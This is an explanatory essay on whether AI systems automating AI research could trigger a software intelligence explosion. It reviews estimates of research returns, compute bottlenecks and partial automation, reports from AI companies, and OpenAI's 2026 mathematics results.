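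When people do the research, better software does not create more researchers. Growth slows as A rises, unless companies keep hiring. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

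Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β, called r or the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, doubling effort more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles effort in the next round.

When β is 1, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the previous one if r is 1.2, and 1.15 times as long if r is 0.8. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

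| Doublings | Total improvement | Years at r = 0.8 | Years at r = 1 | Years at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 20.2 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | about a million-fold | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |

At an r of 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after about 7.7 years, so the equation must stop holding before then. Most models assume that λ cannot exceed 1, in which case the acceleration is a little slower. With λ at 1 and r still at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last.

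A large burst of progress is possible even if r is below 1. Suppose automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.75, so that r is 0.8. Growth immediately becomes four times as fast and then slows, but it does not return to its original rate until software is 10,000 times as efficient as at the start. Claim 4 would be false in this case, although few people would notice the slowdown for some time.

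Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate both effects in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their model holds compute fixed, and its results depend mainly on the initial speed-up, on r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. According to the table, if software could become only 30 times as efficient, it would get there about a year earlier with an r of 1.2 than with an r of 1.

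### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated research loop, so researchers estimate r from the period when people did the work. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the effect of rising research effort must have just balanced the effect of rising difficulty. In that case:

r = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

Calculating r requires both growth rates in doublings per year. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI software gets about 2.5 times as efficient every year, or 1.33 doublings, and that the staff of leading AI companies grows 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07.

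In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson concluded from earlier estimates that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill made separate estimates for different kinds of AI. Tadepalli compares these estimates with his own and with a 2024 study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

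| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | – | 1–4 |

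Most of the six central estimates are above 1, but they are not all independent. Davidson and Houlden say that both Forethought papers draw heavily on the study by Erdil's group. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also objected that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

The data are poor on both sides of the division. Tadepalli mainly measures efficiency by how fast the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions falls, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. By that measure, efficiency more than triples every year. He combines this with three other estimates, one of which is only 9 percent a year. His price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, while his staff figures mostly start in late 2022.

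What counts as research effort can also move r across the threshold. Tadepalli counts only staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also counts the compute that companies use for experiments, and assumes that total effort triples each year. Dividing Tadepalli's growth in efficiency by this growth in effort gives an r of about 0.84 instead of 1.07. Ho and Whitfill are right that the figures make an acceleration hard to rule out, but because the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, an acceleration is just as hard to predict.

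### Whether research would run short of compute

The derivation of r treats research as only thinking, but AI researchers also have to train experimental models to test their ideas. If compute is fixed, a company with a million AI researchers might not be able to run more experiments than it could with a thousand people.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. Extra thinking can replace some experiments, such as when researchers choose them more carefully or first test ideas on small models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the elasticity is above 1, the condition for acceleration is still r > 1. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth can then keep accelerating only if improvements get easier as software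 gets better. In that case a fixed team of human researchers would also have produced an explosion, and Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the estimates depend on how far companies shifted towards it. Whitfill and Wu tried two versions:

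- When they measured compute by total computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so compute and researchers were strong substitutes.
- When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

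The second version fits the worry about compute better, because an experiment on a model the size of GPT-2 may reveal little about a much larger one. But its data are worse, because no company publishes a history of its research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same every year, although the estimate depends on how that number varies. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

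Even the figure of a third is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, not a third as much, though the two sources may define experiments differently.

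Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be of any use. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining gain is about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9 percent a year. If no other gains were available on fixed compute, r would be around 0.1.

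That is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same research as showing that efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest. They suggest that past progress favoured large models because companies knew they would soon have more compute, and so had little reason to look for methods that worked best without it. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find improvements nobody has looked for yet.

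Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too, so the same computers can complete more of them. This helps if researchers can keep experimenting on models of the same size, but less if each improvement has to be tested on a larger model than the last.

Training also takes time. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in AI and the better research that results, and allows part of the gain to be lost. If a new model takes three months to train and test, automated researchers cannot improve themselves every week, whatever r is. Efficient algorithms can shorten the training run, but companies may prefer to use the saved computing power to train a more capable model, as they have often done so far.

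### When AI can do only part of the research

In practice, AI is taking over research gradually, so Tadepalli asks both whether AI gets cheap enough, quickly enough, on the tasks it already does and whether it takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. His model treats tasks as complements, as weak-link models do, so progress depends on whichever of these happens more slowly.

If AI only became more efficient, the tasks humans still do would hold back research. Automating more tasks without making AI more efficient would not be enough either, because the company would have to spread the same number of AI researchers over more work.

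Nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli measures the second kind of progress indirectly. He uses METR's record of the longest tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. He then estimates how work is divided between short and long tasks. By his estimate, each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work that people still do.

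By this method, the second condition holds comfortably, with returns of 3.45 against the required 1, but the first barely holds, at 1.07. When he varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not a 49 percent probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges come from weak historical data. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint seems more reliable, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations.

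Two choices in the model probably make the second condition look easier to meet than it is. The 96 tasks used to estimate how work is divided are METR's test tasks, not a sample of AI researchers' daily work. The method also assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length, but a five-minute decision about which project to drop may be harder for AI than a day of programming. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. In the other direction, it makes little allowance for AI becoming much better than people at choosing research directions.

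Cunningham and colleagues take a shorter route. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and ask how much each extra point would have to help researchers. Their condition is:

returns to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

Increasing efficiency by a factor of e, about 2.7, adds 6.5 index points. If the returns to research are 1, the gain per point must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

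To estimate the actual gain, they compare two of Anthropic's Claude models that are 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is not yet the 15 percent the loop needs to sustain itself. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made staff more than nine times as productive.

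The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it covers only the part of research that people do. But the threshold is also uncertain. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models, the gain needed per point falls to about 8 percent, and the same fourfold gain would be enough to reach it. The calculation is some evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but much weaker evidence that it is far away, especially since Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising.

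### What AI had added to AI research by late 2026

AI companies report a rapid change in how they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that staff are delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that AI cannot yet design its own successor without help. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

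Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development (September 2026) covers more than coding. The company divided its AI research and development into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the time people spent on it. By this measure, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks and did not publish the task list, so outsiders cannot check the result.

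Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, it does not imply a dramatic speed-up. If those tasks took no human time and everyone moved to the other 74 percent, the company could do about 1.35 times as much research. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with tasks it does not lead. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, which is consistent with this rough estimate.

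The same ratings suggest that automation is slower than Tadepalli's model assumes. His figures imply that the share of work only people can do should shrink by about 70 percent in six months, but the share that Claude did not lead shrank by about a quarter between February and August. The comparison is imperfect because companies may take months to hand over work that AI can already do, and his formula is meant for a later stage of automation.

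Much of the disagreement is about how individual productivity affects overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. The author thinks this estimate is far too high. He guesses AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and says the figure is about eight times in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

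To see how far apart these views are, suppose that each 1 percent increase in staff speed raises the pace of progress by the same percentage. If staff must work 40 times as fast to double the pace, then working four times as fast makes progress about 30 percent faster. If they need to work only five times as fast to double it, the same fourfold gain makes progress about 80 percent faster. People who agree on how much AI speeds up an engineer can therefore still disagree about whether AI research has sped up a little or a lot.

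One reason for the gap is that other work becomes the constraint. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now Anthropic's bottleneck, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

Tests of complete research projects are rarer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave the questions from unpublished research papers to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a success rate, but they fit the view that AI has automated the programming in AI research more fully than the judgement.

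### From faster AI research to faster technology

If r were well above 1 and compute were not a constraint, AI software would improve at an accelerating rate, but technology as a whole would speed up only where software was holding it back. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration more likely in the near term in "narrow" abilities, meaning tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making a program run faster. AI could get much better at these tasks without getting much better at running a hospital.

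This can happen even within AI development. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using half the compute, and AI researchers make one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute needed falls by only about half, because the other process still uses as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce "growth spurts" that end when the unimproved process accounts for most of the compute.

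For technology in general, the effect depends on how much of a project's time goes to thinking and computing. If that share is 70 percent and AI makes this work 100 times faster, the project takes 0.3 + 0.7/100 = 0.307 of its original time, so it is about 3.3 times as fast.

| Thinking and computing, as a share of project time | Speed-up if that part is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
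|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making the thinking instant rather than 100 times faster barely changes the result for the 70 percent project. An intelligence explosion that made AI a million times better would therefore add almost nothing to a project that was already waiting for a building permit or a crop to grow. It could help if better thinking reduced the amount of physical work. If AI chose experiments well enough to need only half as many, the physical part would fall from 30 to 15 percent of the original time, and the whole project would be 6.4 times as fast.

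Ordinary software already shows some evidence of this pattern. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

We would expect these figures if coding made up about 36 percent of the work of a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before. Developers might instead be writing more code for each release, or using AI on projects they never finish. But a company that looked only at its coding activity would greatly overestimate how much more software it was giving to customers. Downloads did not rise, which suggests that some of the additional releases were not worth much to anyone.

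### Mathematics and fields that need physical trials

Mathematics is close to the best case for automated research, because a proof requires only thinking and a computer can often check it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. On 8 September, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years and concerns whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

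A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took as much compute as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

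Three hours is very little for a problem that specialists had failed to solve, but the figure may leave out failed attempts. If each family answered one problem and every failed attempt used as much compute as a successful one, the compute per success would be closer to 32 hours. That would still cost little compared with a mathematician's salary.

It is less clear how many of the results are correct, new and important. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. About 42 percent of the main results have a version in Lean. A successful check in Lean is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether the result is new or important.

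News reports disagree about whether OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* states that the group did, while International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* states that it has not endorsed them. The second account fits better with Free Press Journal's statement that nobody had independently verified the claims. OpenAI withheld the prompts and the compute used for each problem. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others can repeat them with the model.

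The Lean-checked proofs are strong evidence that automated research has sped up part of mathematics, but much weaker evidence about the overall rate of technological change. Some of the results improve computer algorithms, according to Engadget, and these could be useful quickly. Most of the others have no obvious connection to anything people make.

In fields that need physical trials, an answer that takes three hours of compute still has to be tested. Insilico's trial of its lung drug would have lasted 12 weeks however quickly the company had designed the molecule. If a battery material takes a week to simulate and four years to get working in a factory, an instant simulation would save only that week. AI could shorten the four years by predicting which factory methods will fail, but someone would still have to test those predictions on real batteries.

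Checking takes time in mathematics too. Specialists usually need months or years to accept a major result, and OpenAI published hundreds of claims in one day. For the 58 percent of main results without a Lean version, the pace of checking now depends on how quickly people can read them or computers can formalise them.
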